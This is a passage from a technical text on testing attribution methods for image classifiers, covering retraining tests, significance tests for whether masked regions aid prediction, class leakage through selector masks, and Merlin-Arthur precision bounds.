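### Fine-tuning on random masks

Both KAFT variants need a separate fine-tuned network for each ranking. In *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) instead fine-tuned one network and used it to test every method. They blanked out one random patch in half of the training images. After fine-tuning, ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 76.1% to 76.9% on whole images, and from 41.9% to 54.0% when each test image was missing the patch whose removal was most damaging.

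*F-Fidelity* (Zheng, Shirani and colleagues, 2024) similarly fine-tunes the network on images with randomly masked pixels, and its test never removes a larger share of pixels than fine-tuning did. Because the masks are random, the network cannot learn to infer the class from their shape. However, fine-tuning may teach the network to manage without a part that it used to need. So if removing that part hurts performance less after fine-tuning, this doesn't prove that distribution shift caused the difference.

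Hesse and colleagues also found that signed scores often predicted the effect of deleting a patch better than magnitudes did. Ignoring the sign therefore fixes a problem in retraining tests but does not improve attribution scores in general.

Rong and colleagues argue that filling in the removed pixels well makes retraining unnecessary. When they used interpolation, they ranked attribution methods similarly with and without retraining. The correlation between the rankings was 0.84 when they removed the most important pixels first and 0.94 when they removed the least important first. Skipping retraining cut the time per method from 65 minutes with ROAR to 33 seconds. But two tests can rank methods in the same order and still give different estimates of how much accuracy a classifier loses without a given feature.

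### Retraining with a hypothesised feature

A tester who has chosen a feature in advance can mask it in every training and test image, train several networks, and compare them with networks trained on images with random regions of the same shape masked. This doesn't require attribution scores, so the sign issue doesn't arise. Dai and colleagues' tests add a p-value to a comparison of this kind.

As with the two squares, the result shows whether pixels are useful for predicting the label, not whether the original network relies on them. The table lists what we can conclude from each variant. "Top pixels" are those that an attribution method scored highest for the original network.

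| Variant | Question | What the answer concerns |
|---|---|---|
| ROAR | How well can a new network classify images without the top pixels? | The data |
| ROAR by magnitude | How well can a new network classify images without the pixels that have the largest scores of either sign? | The data |
| KEAR | How well can a new network classify images from the top pixels alone? | The data |
| KAFT | How well can the original network adapt to the top pixels alone? | Both |
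| KAFT-C | Do the original network's earlier layers extract enough from the top pixels for a new final layer to classify the image? | Both, but mainly the original network |
| Fine-tuning on random masks | How much does the output change when a network accustomed to missing pixels loses these ones? | Mainly the original network, if fine-tuning has changed it little |
| Retraining without a hypothesised feature | Can a new network classify images equally well without this feature? | The data |

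## Significance tests for whether a region helps prediction

After retraining without a region, the tester compares the loss of a network trained on whole images with the loss of one trained on masked images. The losses will differ a little even if the region is useless, because chance affects both the choice of images and the training. Dai and colleagues designed a significance test for this comparison. This test and the later alternatives to it concern the data rather than any particular network. The tester trains new networks only to approximate the best possible predictors.

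### The equal-risk null hypothesis

The null hypothesis is that region S has no predictive relevance. In the notation used earlier, the best possible predictors on whole images (f⋆) and on masked images (g⋆) have the same risk:

R(f⋆) − R_S(g⋆) = 0

The alternative hypothesis is that the difference is below zero, meaning that even the best predictor does worse without S. In the example with two matching squares, the null hypothesis is true for square A even if the tester's own network uses only A.

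The meaning of the null hypothesis depends on the loss. Dai and colleagues prove that under cross-entropy it is equivalent to conditional independence of the label and S given the rest of the image:

P(Y = y | whole image) = P(Y = y | pixels outside S)

for every class y and almost every image. The proof is short. Under cross-entropy, the best predictor outputs the true probability of each class. The extra risk without S is then the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the probabilities given the whole image and those given only the rest. This divergence is a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are. It is never negative, and it is zero only when they are identical, so the average can be zero only if S almost never changes the probabilities.

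For other losses, conditional independence still implies equal risk, but the converse doesn't hold. Suppose the rest of an X-ray gives pneumonia a probability of 0.75, and S raises this to 0.9 in half of such cases and lowers it to 0.6 in the other half. The best guess is "pneumonia" either way, so the error rate is 25% with or without S, and the null hypothesis of equal risk is true when the loss is the error rate. Under cross-entropy, the null hypothesis is false, because the risk is 0.562 without S and 0.499 with it. A p-value is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports the loss.

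S can contain any number of pixels, which helps when each pixel has little effect on its own. Dai and colleagues simulated 1,000 examples with five correlated inputs, where the label depended weakly on the first three. Their test gave a p-value of 0.003 for those three inputs together. An existing test that leaves out one input at a time gave p-values of 0.13, 0.79 and 0.18 for them.

### The one-split test

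The main version of the test has five steps:

1. Split the labelled images at random into an estimation sample of n images and an inference sample of m images.
2. Train one network, f̂, on the whole images in the estimation sample and another, ĝ, on masked copies of them.
3. For each inference image, subtract the loss of ĝ on the masked image from the loss of f̂ on the whole image, and add a little random noise:

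   Δ_j = ℓ(f̂(X_j), Y_j) − ℓ(ĝ(Z_j), Y_j) + ρε_j

Here ε_j is a draw from the standard normal distribution and ρ sets the size of the noise.
4. Divide the mean of these differences by its standard error to get the statistic Λ = mean(Δ) / (σ̂/√m), where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the differences.
5. Compute the p-value Φ(Λ), the probability that a standard normal variable is at most Λ.

The split is necessary because a large network can memorise its training images, and its losses on them would then be misleadingly low.

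Suppose the inference sample has 1,000 images, the mean difference is −0.012 and the standard deviation is 0.15. The standard error is 0.15/√1000, or 0.0047, so Λ is about −2.5 and the p-value is about 0.006. At a level of 0.05, the tester rejects the null hypothesis and concludes that the region helps prediction. With the same mean and standard deviation but only 250 images, Λ would be −1.26 and the p-value 0.10. Because the p-value depends on the sample size, the tester should also report the estimated effect, here 0.012.

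### Why the test adds noise

The test deliberately adds noise to the measurement because Λ can otherwise be large even when S is irrelevant. In that case, as the estimation sample grows, both networks approach the same ideal predictor, and their losses on any one image become almost equal. The mean difference and the standard deviation both shrink, but Λ depends on their ratio, which can stay large if one network happens to have learned slightly better than the other.

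Suppose S is irrelevant, but f̂ beats ĝ by 0.001 on average through luck in training, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.01. With 1,000 images, Λ is −3.2 and the p-value is 0.0008, a false positive. Adding noise with ρ = 0.1 raises the standard deviation to about 0.1, so Λ is about −0.3 on average, which corresponds to a p-value of 0.38.

Dai and colleagues measured the problem on simulated regression data rather than images, testing inputs they knew to be irrelevant. The table shows how often each version of the test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis at the 0.05 level. The two-split test, described below, avoids the problem in another way.

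| Examples | One-split without noise | One-split with noise | Two-split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.083 | 0.057 | 0.048 |
| 6,000 | 0.109 | 0.053 | 0.051 |
| 10,000 | 0.193 | 0.061 | 0.047 |

Without noise, the error rate rose with the size of the dataset, so collecting more data would have made matters worse.

Despite the noise, a large enough inference sample would still reveal the difference in training quality, because the standard error keeps falling as m grows. The theory therefore requires m to grow more slowly than n^(2γ) if the networks' excess risk shrinks in proportion to n^(−γ). Nobody knows γ for a real network, so Dai and colleagues offer a cautious rule that works for any γ above zero. As the dataset grows, the rule puts almost all the extra images into training. In their illustration, it sets aside 1,000 of 2,000 images for inference, 1,312 of 10,000, and 1,664 of 100,000.

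A second rule, called heuristic, gives the test more power. The tester shuffles the contents of S among the images, so that S carries no information about the label, and trains both networks on the shuffled images. The tester then reshuffles the inference images many times, counts how often the test rejects, and looks for a split and a noise level that keep this rate at or below α.

But shuffling also breaks the link between S and its surroundings, so the networks may make different errors on real images. A permutation test compares results on real data with results on shuffled data, retraining for each shuffle. In the same paper's simulation with strongly correlated inputs, this test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis 97% of the time, compared with 3% for the one-split test.

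Noise also makes the result partly random. In the worked example, suppose noise with ρ = 0.1 accounts for part of the standard deviation of 0.15. Drawing the noise again would typically change Λ by about 0.67, enough to raise the p-value from 0.006 to 0.03 with the same networks and images.

### The two-split test and repeated splits

The two-split test needs no added noise. The tester divides the inference sample into halves, scores f̂ on one half and ĝ on the other, pairs up the losses, and takes the difference within each pair. Each difference is between losses on two unrelated images. Because some images are harder than others, the differences have a large standard deviation even when the two networks are almost identical.

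This protection greatly reduces power. Suppose each network's loss has a standard deviation of 0.5 across images. The 1,000 inference images from the earlier example then give 500 pairs, whose differences have a standard deviation of 0.71. The same mean difference of −0.012 gives a Λ of −0.38 and a p-value of 0.35, compared with 0.006 for the one-split test. In the hardest case of one simulation by Dai and colleagues, with 6,000 examples, the one-split test detected the relevant inputs 61% of the time and the two-split test 18%.

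The results of both versions depend on how the images happen to be split into the two samples. Dai and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure U times, usually between three and ten, and combine the p-values. Choosing the smallest p-value would produce too many false positives. Hommel's method sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, multiplies the q-th by U/q, takes the lowest result, and multiplies it by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/U. For the p-values 0.004, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.20, the lowest result is 5 × 0.004, or 0.02. Multiplying this by 2.28 gives a combined p-value of 0.046. The method is valid even though the repeated splits reuse the same images.

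In the simulation above, combining five splits raised the power of the one-split test from 61% to 86%, but lowered that of the two-split test from 18% to 10%. In one simulated setting, the Bonferroni method, which multiplies the smallest p-value by U, had a Type I error of 0.097, while Hommel's had 0.054. Bonferroni's method is guaranteed to stay within 0.05 if every individual p-value is valid, so the individual p-values can't all have been exactly valid in that setting.

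### Handwritten digits and chest X-rays

For the MNIST test mentioned earlier, Dai and colleagues used the 14,251 images of 7s and 9s. They painted one rectangle black in every image and trained a convolutional network with about 1.2 million weights on each version of the data. The two-split p-values were 0.96 and 0.57 for the two lower rectangles, and 0.000011 for the one over the loop of the 9.

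They ran the same test on 5,863 chest X-rays labelled "pneumonia" or "normal", with one rectangle over each lung and one between them. The table gives the p-values for both datasets. The combined tests used three splits for the digits and five for the X-rays.

| Region masked | One-split | Two-split | Combined one-split | Combined two-split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: rows 19–28, columns 13–20 | 0.174 | 0.959 | 0.385 | 0.544 |
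| Digits: rows 21–28, columns 4–13 | 0.329 | 0.569 | 1.000 | 0.192 |
| Digits: rows 7–16, columns 9–16 | Below 0.001 | 0.000011 | Below 0.001 | Below 0.001 |
| X-rays: lung on the left of the image | 0.026 | 0.212 | 0.041 | 0.053 |
| X-rays: between the lungs | 0.995 | 0.561 | 0.635 | 0.754 |
| X-rays: lung on the right of the image | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.075 | 0.084 |

Dai and colleagues take the null hypothesis to be true for the two lower rectangles in the digits because 7s and 9s look alike there, and they count the high p-values as successes. But networks can use patterns that people don't notice, and the null hypothesis is true only if the rectangles don't improve prediction at all. If the slant of the stem helped to classify even a few ambiguous digits, the best predictor would do slightly worse without it, and the null hypothesis would be false. A high p-value can't rule out such a small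 effect.

The MNIST result is therefore good evidence that the test can detect a useful region, but weak evidence that it does not flag useless ones. The simulations are better evidence for the second claim because their irrelevant inputs are known. With 2,000 to 10,000 examples and the heuristic tuning, the one-split test had a Type I error between 0.043 and 0.050. A dataset such as BlockMNIST, where one block has no information about the label, would allow the same check on images.

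The X-ray results are less clear. Only the one-split test is significant at 0.05 for both lungs, and neither result remains significant if the threshold is divided by three, to 0.017, to correct for testing three regions. Pneumonia can affect both lungs, so each lung may contain much of the same information as the other. Masking both at once would probably make the test more sensitive, just as larger regions gave clearer results for facial expressions and CIFAR-100. However, such tests are slow, and the combined one-split test on the X-rays took about 18 hours.

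### Facial expressions under two losses

In January 2025, Zhang, Huang and colleagues reran the combined one-split test on 11,700 photographs of seven facial expressions in *Testing Conditional Mean Independence Using Generative Neural Networks*. They compared the simple loss with cross-entropy. To get a rough idea of which regions matter, they also trained a separate network on each set of masked images and recorded its accuracy.

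The two losses gave different results. With the simple loss, most p-values for the left eye and for both eyes were above or close to 0.05, although accuracy was noticeably lower without those regions. With cross-entropy, the p-values were generally lower, and some fell below 0.05 even for the nose and the top left corner, where masking hardly affected accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that the low p-values for the nose and corner are false positives. Accuracy can't show whether they are right, because a region may change the class probabilities without changing the best guess, as in the pneumonia example. Such an effect is plausible for the nose, but less so for a corner that shows mostly hair or background.

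They also criticise the test's power. Let Δ be the typical change that the region makes to the expected label. With squared error as the loss, predicting without the region raises the risk by Δ², so halving Δ cuts this increase to a quarter. The tester then needs about 16 times as many images to detect it. Zhang and colleagues designed a test that needs only about four times as many for the same halving.

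Their simulations partly support the criticism. At a nominal level of 5%, the one-split test produced no false positives in 500 runs, so it was more conservative than necessary. They then adjusted every test to the same actual false positive rate. In a linear example with 400 observations, the one-split test detected a weak effect concentrated in two inputs 15% of the time, compared with 99% for the new test. In a non-linear example with 200 observations, however, the one-split test had the higher detection rate, 46% compared with 19%.

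### Age from a partly covered face

The new test has a slightly different null hypothesis, called conditional mean independence. For age, the hypothesis is that the expected age given the whole face equals the expected age given the face without S. The best predictor under squared error outputs the expected value, so this is the equal-risk null hypothesis for that loss. It can hold even if S contains information about how uncertain the age is.

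Zhang and colleagues train one network to predict age from the masked face, and a generative network to draw likely content for S from the rest of the face. Each photograph then gives two errors: the difference between the real and predicted age, and the difference between the real and generated region. If S adds nothing, an unusual region should not go with an unusual age error. The test statistic is

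T = average over pairs of faces j and k of U_jk × V_jk × K_jk

V_jk is the product of the two age errors. U_jk measures how similarly the two real regions differ from the generated ones, and K_jk gives more weight to pairs whose visible parts look alike. To find the p-value, they give each face a random sign, multiply each pair's term by the signs of its two faces, and recalculate T. They do this 1,000 times and count how often the new T exceeds the original.

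This design can use less accurate networks than a direct comparison of predictions can. The two networks' errors affect the result mainly through their product, which has to shrink faster than n^(−0.5). Statisticians call this double robustness. For example, it is enough for each error to shrink as n^(−0.3), because their product then shrinks as n^(−0.6).

Zhang and colleagues applied the test to ten subsamples of 2,000 photographs, drawn from 16,425 UTKFace photographs of people aged 20 to 59. The median p-value was above 0.05 when they covered the mouth, the nose or the top left corner, and below 0.05 when they covered the eyes or the whole face. They conclude that the mouth and nose are not important for estimating age. With only 2,000 faces per test, a more cautious conclusion is that the test found no significant loss from covering them.

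A 2024 test by Cai, Guo and Zhong gave different results on the same data. The version that combines several splits found every region significant, even the corner, and its false positive rate in the simulations reached 17% at a nominal level of 5%. The single-split version found the nose significant but not the mouth or the eyes, even though covering the eyes increased the prediction error more than covering the nose did.

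### The rerun with networks trained from scratch

Zhang and colleagues used age predictors pretrained on ImageNet. In *On the Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing In Practice* (December 2025), He, Pogodin and colleagues reran the code with these networks and then with the same design trained from random weights. The networks trained from scratch predicted age less accurately and gave lower p-values for every region.

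How a tester initialises a network can't change whether the mouth helps to predict age, so the lower p-values are more likely to come from the networks' errors than from information in the regions. But this doesn't show that the original p-values were right, since nobody knows whether the null hypothesis is true for the nose or mouth.

Poor predictions can create a false positive. Suppose grey hair is linked to both age and wrinkles around the mouth, and the wrinkles add no information about age beyond what the hair provides. An age predictor that ignores hair will guess too low for grey-haired people, and a generative network that ignores hair will draw their mouths too smooth. Both errors are larger for grey-haired people, so they are correlated, and the test wrongly indicates that the mouth helps to predict age.

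Testing more faces doesn't solve this problem. He et al. show that if the networks' errors stay the same while the test sample size n grows, the statistic settles at a value above zero. The threshold for significance falls in proportion to 1/n, so a false positive eventually becomes almost certain. Using separate images for training and testing doesn't prevent this either, because two networks can make related errors even if they trained on different images.

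In simulations with 200 training and 200 test examples, at a level of 0.05, the Type I error was 0.21 when both quantities depended on the same part of the remaining data and 0.10 when they depended on different parts. In a simpler simulation, the error rate stayed under control with 1,000 training examples instead of 200.

These results apply to a family of tests that includes the one Zhang and colleagues used for age, but not the one-split test. The one-split test has a related weakness, because a difference in how well its two networks learned can look like an effect of the region. With either kind of test, the tester should report the networks' accuracy and repeat the test with other network designs or starting weights, because a result that changes with these choices is poor evidence about the data.

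### Why no test works for every distribution

Better networks reduce these errors but can't remove a limit that Shah and Peters proved in 2020 for continuous variables. If a test, at a given sample size, keeps its Type I error at or below α for every distribution in which conditional independence holds, then its power is at most α for every distribution in which conditional independence fails. At α = 0.05, such a test is no more likely to detect dependence than a procedure that ignores the data and rejects the null hypothesis at random 5% of the time.

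He and colleagues illustrate the reason with three numbers, A, B and C. C is random, and D is its thirtieth decimal digit. A is D plus random noise, and B is D plus separate random noise. A and B are strongly related, but only because both contain D. Since C determines D, they are independent given C. A tester would conclude that they depend on each other even given C, because C appears unrelated to either. Shah and Peters showed that for every real dependence a test might detect, there is a disguised case of independence like this one that the test cannot distinguish from it.

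In a test of a facial region, A is the person's age, B is the region and C is the rest of the face. The rest of the face could contain a pattern, too faint for any network to learn, that carries everything the region reveals about age. The theorem doesn't strictly apply to digital images, because they have a finite number of possible values. But hardly any two photographs match exactly outside the region, so the tester can't rely on comparing matching images and has to assume that people whose faces are similar outside the region are similar in age.

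Every usable test relies on an assumption of this kind. Dai and colleagues assume that the networks' excess risk shrinks fast enough as the training sample grows, and Zhang and colleagues make a similar assumption about the product of two errors. Both tests' guarantees hold only if the networks learn well enough, which the tester can't fully verify.

He and colleagues traced the difficulty to this learning step. They proved that a tester who knew the true averages of the relevant quantities, given the rest of the image, could build a test that controls Type I error at every sample size and detects any dependence with enough data. They also doubt that contrived cases like the thirtieth decimal explain why tests so often fail in practice, since ordinary prediction errors are enough to cause these failures.

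### Comparing distributions across two kinds of input

In June 2026, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Testing Equality of Conditional Distributions via Generative Models*, introduced a test with a different null hypothesis. It compares two samples, such as whole faces with their ages and cropped faces with theirs. If X₁ and X₂ are the two kinds of input and Y₁ and Y₂ the labels, the null hypothesis is

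P(Y₁ | X₁ = x) = P(Y₂ | X₂ = x) for almost every x.

The tester checks whether the same input values imply the same distribution of labels in both samples. To do this, the tester trains one generative model per sample to produce likely labels for a given input. Each model then generates labels for the other sample's inputs, and the tester compares the generated labels with the real ones. The theory requires each model's error to shrink faster than n^(−1/4).

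Because the test compares whole distributions, it can detect changes that leave the average label the same. It can also test several labels together. Gao and colleagues built two groups of faces with similar distributions of age and of gender, but the older people were more often men in one group and more often women in the other. Testing gender alone showed essentially no difference between the groups and testing age alone showed little, but nearly all the p-values from testing age and gender together were below 0.05.

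For a test closer to masking, they used a fixed, pretrained ResNet-18 to convert each of the same 16,425 UTKFace photographs into 512 numbers. They compared whole images with four kinds of altered input, using 2,000 faces per sample and 50 random splits.

| Compared with whole images | P-values |
|---|---|
| Central crop that keeps most of the face | Spread widely between 0 and 1 |
| Smaller crop from the middle of the face | More than half above 0.05 |
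| Four corners of the image only | More than three quarters below 0.05 |
| Random noise | All close to 0 |

The test responds more strongly as more of the face disappears, but a low p-value alone doesn't show that the missing pixels help to predict age. For example, turning a photograph into its negative loses no information, so the equal-risk null hypothesis is true. But the same pixel values can show a different face in a negative, and therefore imply a different age, so the null hypothesis of Gao and colleagues can be false. Similarly, cropping may change what the 512 numbers mean as well as how much they reveal. To find out whether the missing pixels help, the tester still has to compare predictions made with and without them.

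## When the choice of pixels gives away the answer

Retraining tests such as ROAR and KEAR depend on a selector, a procedure that picks different pixels in each image. The selector usually relies on a network that already recognises the class. The selector's choice of pixels can therefore reveal the class to the network trained for the test, even if the pixels themselves contain no information about it.

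### Sea for boats, sky for islands

Wäldchen and colleagues illustrate the problem with pictures of boats and islands. Sea and sky appear equally often in both classes, so neither helps to tell the classes apart. But suppose a selector shows only the sea in pictures of boats and only the sky in pictures of islands. A classifier trained on these masked images can reach 100% accuracy without ever seeing a boat or an island.

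Turan quantifies this in *Extending Merlin-Arthur Classifiers for Improved Interpretability*. Masking the pictures raises the probability of "boat" given sea from 0.5 to 1, and the mutual information between sea and the class from 0 to 1 bit, the maximum for two equally common classes.

A fixed rectangle can't leak the class in this way because it is the same in every image, but an object mask can, even if the tester chose the feature in advance. For example, a classifier can still recognize a giraffe from the shape of the hole left by masking it.

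Rong and colleagues separate the two sources of information. Let C be the class, M the mask and X′ the image after masking and filling. Then

I(X′; C) = I(X′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | X′)

The left side is the information available to a retrained classifier. On the right, the first term is the information the pixel values add once the mask is known, and the second is the information in the mask alone. The third is the information the mask would still add once the filled image is known, so it is large when the fill hides the mask well. With a grey fill, the boat example gives 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. If the fill restored the missing sea or sky so well that nobody could tell which part was original, the sum would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

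If the choice of pixels reveals the class, accuracy after retraining rises. KEAR therefore overrates a selector that leaks the class this way, and ROAR can underrate a good selector. In an example from Rong and colleagues, the class is whether an object is on the left or the right of the picture. A good attribution method leads ROAR to mask the object, but the retrained classifier can still tell the class from the position of the mask.

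### A classifier that sees only the mask

The direct control is to train a classifier on the masks alone, with 1 for each pixel kept and 0 for each pixel removed. Any accuracy beyond guessing must come from the choice of pixels, because the classifier never receives their values.

Rong and colleagues ran this control on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 and masks from several attribution methods. For one variant of Integrated Gradients, the classifier reached almost 80% accuracy from masks alone, compared with 85% from whole images and 10% from guessing.

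These figures show that high accuracy after retraining on such images is no evidence that the selected pixels are informative. The pixel values may still carry more information than a gain of five percentage points suggests, because the mask may carry much of the same information. If the mask-only classifier does no better than guessing, the accuracy probably comes from the pixel values, although the classifier may have failed to learn a complicated code in the mask. Carter and colleagues' retraining on 5% of the pixels needs the same control.

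### Selectors that learn a code

The leak can be much worse when the selector is a neural network. L2X and INVASE, two methods for explaining predictions quickly, train a selector together with a predictor. The selector receives the whole image and outputs a mask, and the predictor predicts the class from the remaining pixels. Training rewards the pair for correct predictions from few pixels.

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) proved in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that this reward favours encoding the class in the choice of pixels. If the image determines the class, there are no more classes than pixels, and each extra pixel carries a penalty, the best solution keeps at most one pixel per image. The selector itself classifies the image, then signals the class through the position of the pixel it keeps. MNIST has only ten classes, and its images have far more than ten pixels.

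To detect codes, they built EVAL-X, a network trained on images in which each pixel has a 50% chance of being kept. Random masks contain no information about the class, so EVAL-X has to learn from pixel values. They also built REAL-X, which trains its selector using a predictor trained on randomly masked images. BASE-X, a control, uses the same optimisation as REAL-X but trains the selector and predictor jointly. The table gives accuracy on MNIST, where a network given whole images scored 97.8%.

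| Selector | Accuracy with its own predictor | Accuracy with EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's choice of pixels clearly gives away the answer, because no single pixel of a handwritten digit could identify the digit 96% of the time. It is less clear that INVASE's does. Jethani and colleagues note that INVASE selected much the same pixels for every digit, which means its choice could reveal little about which digit it was. Its low score may be partly due to EVAL-X, which almost always received between 350 and 434 pixels in training and may perform poorly with far fewer. The comparison also favours REAL-X, whose predictor was trained with the same kind of random masks as EVAL-X.

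Better evidence for REAL-X comes from chest X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart. With EVAL-X, the three jointly trained methods scored 52–54%, little better than guessing between two classes. Two radiologists ranked the selections for 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

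EVAL-X can also miss a code. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes selectors for film reviews that encode a prediction by choosing words statistically linked to the predicted class. With ten words per review, EVAL-X reached 83.7% accuracy, too high to flag the selections as a code. An image selector could do the same by first predicting "boat" and then selecting the patch that looks most like part of a boat.

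### Relevant features that never appear

A code can also hide a feature that matters. Jethani and colleagues give the example of troponin, a blood marker of heart injury. A heart scan may be the best guide to a patient's risk of death if troponin is abnormal, and a chest X-ray may be better if it is normal. A selector can pass the predictor the scan when troponin is abnormal and the X-ray when it is normal. The predictor can then infer the troponin result from which of the two it receives, so the selector never has to include troponin.

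In three simulated datasets with a switch of this kind, REAL-X selected the switching feature every time, while L2X selected it in 24–62% of cases and INVASE in 38–47%. *Hide&Seek* (2026) shows that L2X and INVASE can still leak when the output depends only on which range a feature falls in, such as whether it is positive or negative.

*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage for Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024) sets a stricter standard, under which knowing the selection should not change the probabilities of the hidden values. Its example has a label that is the sum of two independent features. With two features that are each 0 or 1, a selector could use this code:

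| True values | What the selector shows | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | Nothing | 0 |
| 0, 1 | First feature is 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | Second feature is 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | First feature is 1 | 2 |

The selector hides five of the eight values, or 62.5%, but a predictor that knows the code can recover all of them.

### Precision and mutual information

Wäldchen and colleagues measure the information in the selected pixels without counting what the selection reveals. If a selector takes the partial image z from image y, the precision of z is

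P(c(x) = c(y) | x contains z)

where c gives the true class and x is a random image from the whole dataset. It doesn't matter whether the selector would have chosen z in x. Sea therefore has a precision of 0.5, because half of all the pictures that contain sea show islands.

The average precision p of a selector is the mean over the features it picks. Wäldchen and colleagues show that the average mutual information between these features and the class is at least

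H(c) − H_b(p), where H_b(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

H(c) is the uncertainty about the class before seeing anything, which is 1 bit for two equally common classes. The minimum is 0 bits at a precision of 0.5 and 1 bit at a precision of 1.

Counting the images that contain a feature estimates its precision only when the feature is small and the images are simple. Photographs seldom match exactly, so the tester needs an indirect bound on precision for them.

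### Merlin, Arthur and Morgana

The Merlin-Arthur classifier (2024) provides such a bound by training three programs together. Merlin, a cooperative selector, shows the classifier Arthur a limited number of pixels that should lead to the right class. Morgana, an adversarial selector, shows Arthur pixels from the same image that should lead to the wrong one. Arthur gets no label showing which selector chose the pixels, and it may answer "don't know".

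The code for boats and islands fails in this game. If Arthur has learned that sea means "boat", Morgana can show the sea in a picture of an island. Arthur's best response is to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to show something that appears in only one class, such as part of the boat.

Two error rates describe how well the game went, and a tester can measure both on test images:

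- The completeness error ε_c is how often Arthur fails to give the right class from Merlin's pixels.
- The soundness error ε_s is how often Arthur gives the wrong class from Morgana's pixels. "Don't know" does not count as an error here.

Each error rate is taken from the class where it is higher. The sea-and-sky code has a completeness error of 0 but a soundness error of 1. If Arthur always answers "don't know", the completeness error is 1 and the soundness error is 0.

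Wäldchen and colleagues tested the effect of Morgana on MNIST images of the digits 1 to 5. Merlin and Arthur kept their error rate low without Morgana, even when the selected pixels contained little information about the digit, so the choice of pixels must have conveyed the answer. With Morgana, this hidden communication fell to about zero, and the error rate rose when Merlin could show only a few pixels.

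In a test on census records, Arthur had to identify men and women from one field per person, and Merlin was penalized for showing the field "sex". Without a requirement for soundness, Merlin signaled the answer by showing education for men and working hours for women. When training also required high soundness and the penalty was large, this code no longer worked and accuracy fell to 45%.

### The bound on precision

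Low error rates alone don't guarantee informative features. The bound also depends on Morgana's skill and on how features are distributed in the data.

The relative success rate α compares Morgana with Merlin on images that contain at least one of the features Merlin uses to convince Arthur of a class. For each class, the ratio is Morgana's rate of convincing Arthur of that class when it is wrong, divided by Merlin's rate when it is right, and α is the lower of the two ratios. If α is small, Arthur may seem sound only because Morgana searches badly.

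In an extreme example, Merlin shows k pixels whose values add up to a particular number. In one class, these are the only non-zero pixels, so they are easy to find. Each image in the other class contains the same k pixels among many other non-zero pixels, and finding them means solving the subset-sum problem, which is NP-hard. Arthur can classify perfectly from pixels that reveal nothing about the class, because Morgana rarely finds them in the other class.

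The asymmetric feature correlation κ measures whether features are spread out in one class but packed together in the other. For any group of features, take only the images that contain at least one of them. For each feature z in the group, compute

(share of these images in the other class that contain z) / (share of these images in this class that contain z)

We average the highest ratio among each image's features over all images in this class. κ is the largest of these averages across all groups and both classes.

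With B for the frequency of the more common class divided by that of the rarer one, the bound is

precision ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κε_s/α) / (1 − ε_c + κε_s/(αB))

The proof first treats Merlin's convincing features for a class as one group. When completeness is high, most images in that class contain at least one of these features, and when soundness is high and Morgana is capable, few images in the other class do. The presence of a feature from the group therefore indicates the class, and κ limits how much less informative individual features can be than the group.

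Suppose the completeness error is 0.05, the soundness error is 0.02, the classes are balanced and α is 1. If κ is 1, precision is at least 0.95 − 0.02/0.97, which is about 0.93. The table shows how the guarantee weakens as κ grows.

| κ | Minimum precision | Minimum mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.93 | 0.63 bits |
| 10 | 0.78 | 0.23 bits |
| 100 | 0.27 | None |

When the error rates are fixed, the bound depends only on the ratio κ/α, so a Morgana with a tenth of Merlin's success rate weakens it as much as a tenfold increase in κ.

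### Fish and fruit

Wäldchen and colleagues built a dataset of 14 images to show why κ is necessary. The first class has six images with a different fish in each, and one image with all six fruits. The second class has six images with a different fruit in each, and one image with all six fish.

Merlin shows a fish for the first class and a fruit for the second whenever possible, and Arthur answers with the matching class. This strategy fails only for the two crowded images, which are also the only ones in which Morgana can fool Arthur, so both error rates are 1/7. But each individual fish or fruit appears once in each class, so its precision is only 0.5.

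A given fish appears in one of the six images with fish in the first class and in the only image with fish in the second. The ratio of the second frequency to the first is 1 divided by 1/6, so κ is 6. With α and B equal to 1, the bound gives a precision of at least 6/7 − 1/2, or 0.36. With n fish and n fruits instead of six, it gives 1/2 − 1/(n + 1), which is 0.49 for n = 100. The true precision is always 0.5, so no general bound could be much better for such data.

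A related theorem avoids κ by leaving out some images. If Morgana always finds a misleading feature when one exists, the theorem guarantees that Merlin's features completely determine the class in some part of the dataset. In this example, that part is the 12 images with a single item.

### Tests on pairs of digits

To compare the bound with actual precision, Wäldchen and colleagues trained classifiers to tell 2s from 4s and 6s from 9s in MNIST. They estimated precision by searching the dataset for other images that contained the same pixels. One feature from a 4 appeared in 13 images, all 4s, and one from a 2 appeared in 16 images, all 2s.

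The bound was close to the estimated precision when Merlin could show many pixels, but far below it when Merlin could show only a few. One reason is that Arthur tended to give up on one of the two digits when he saw so few pixels. The completeness error is measured on the worse class, so the bound dropped even if Arthur still recognised the other digit well. The bound was also too low when Merlin was a trained network and Morgana searched each test image directly, because this gave Morgana an advantage.

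Wäldchen and colleagues calculated the bound by assuming that κ and α do not weaken it much. The estimated precision was always above this bound, which they count as evidence for the assumption. The evidence is weak, because the features could be precise for other reasons even if κ were large, though a precision below the bound would have disproved the assumption.

Nobody can yet measure κ for a real image dataset. Wäldchen and colleagues proved that κ can't exceed the largest number of features in any one image, but this limit is too high to be useful. If the features are squares of a fixed size, an MNIST image has at most 784 of them, one for each position. If κ were 784 and the completeness error 0.05, guaranteeing a precision of 0.9 would require a soundness error of about 1 in 16,000, which is too small to measure on MNIST's 10,000 test images. If a feature can be any set of pixels,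 the limit grows exponentially with the size of the image. They conjecture that groups of features with a high κ are hard for Merlin to find even if they exist.

### Larger images

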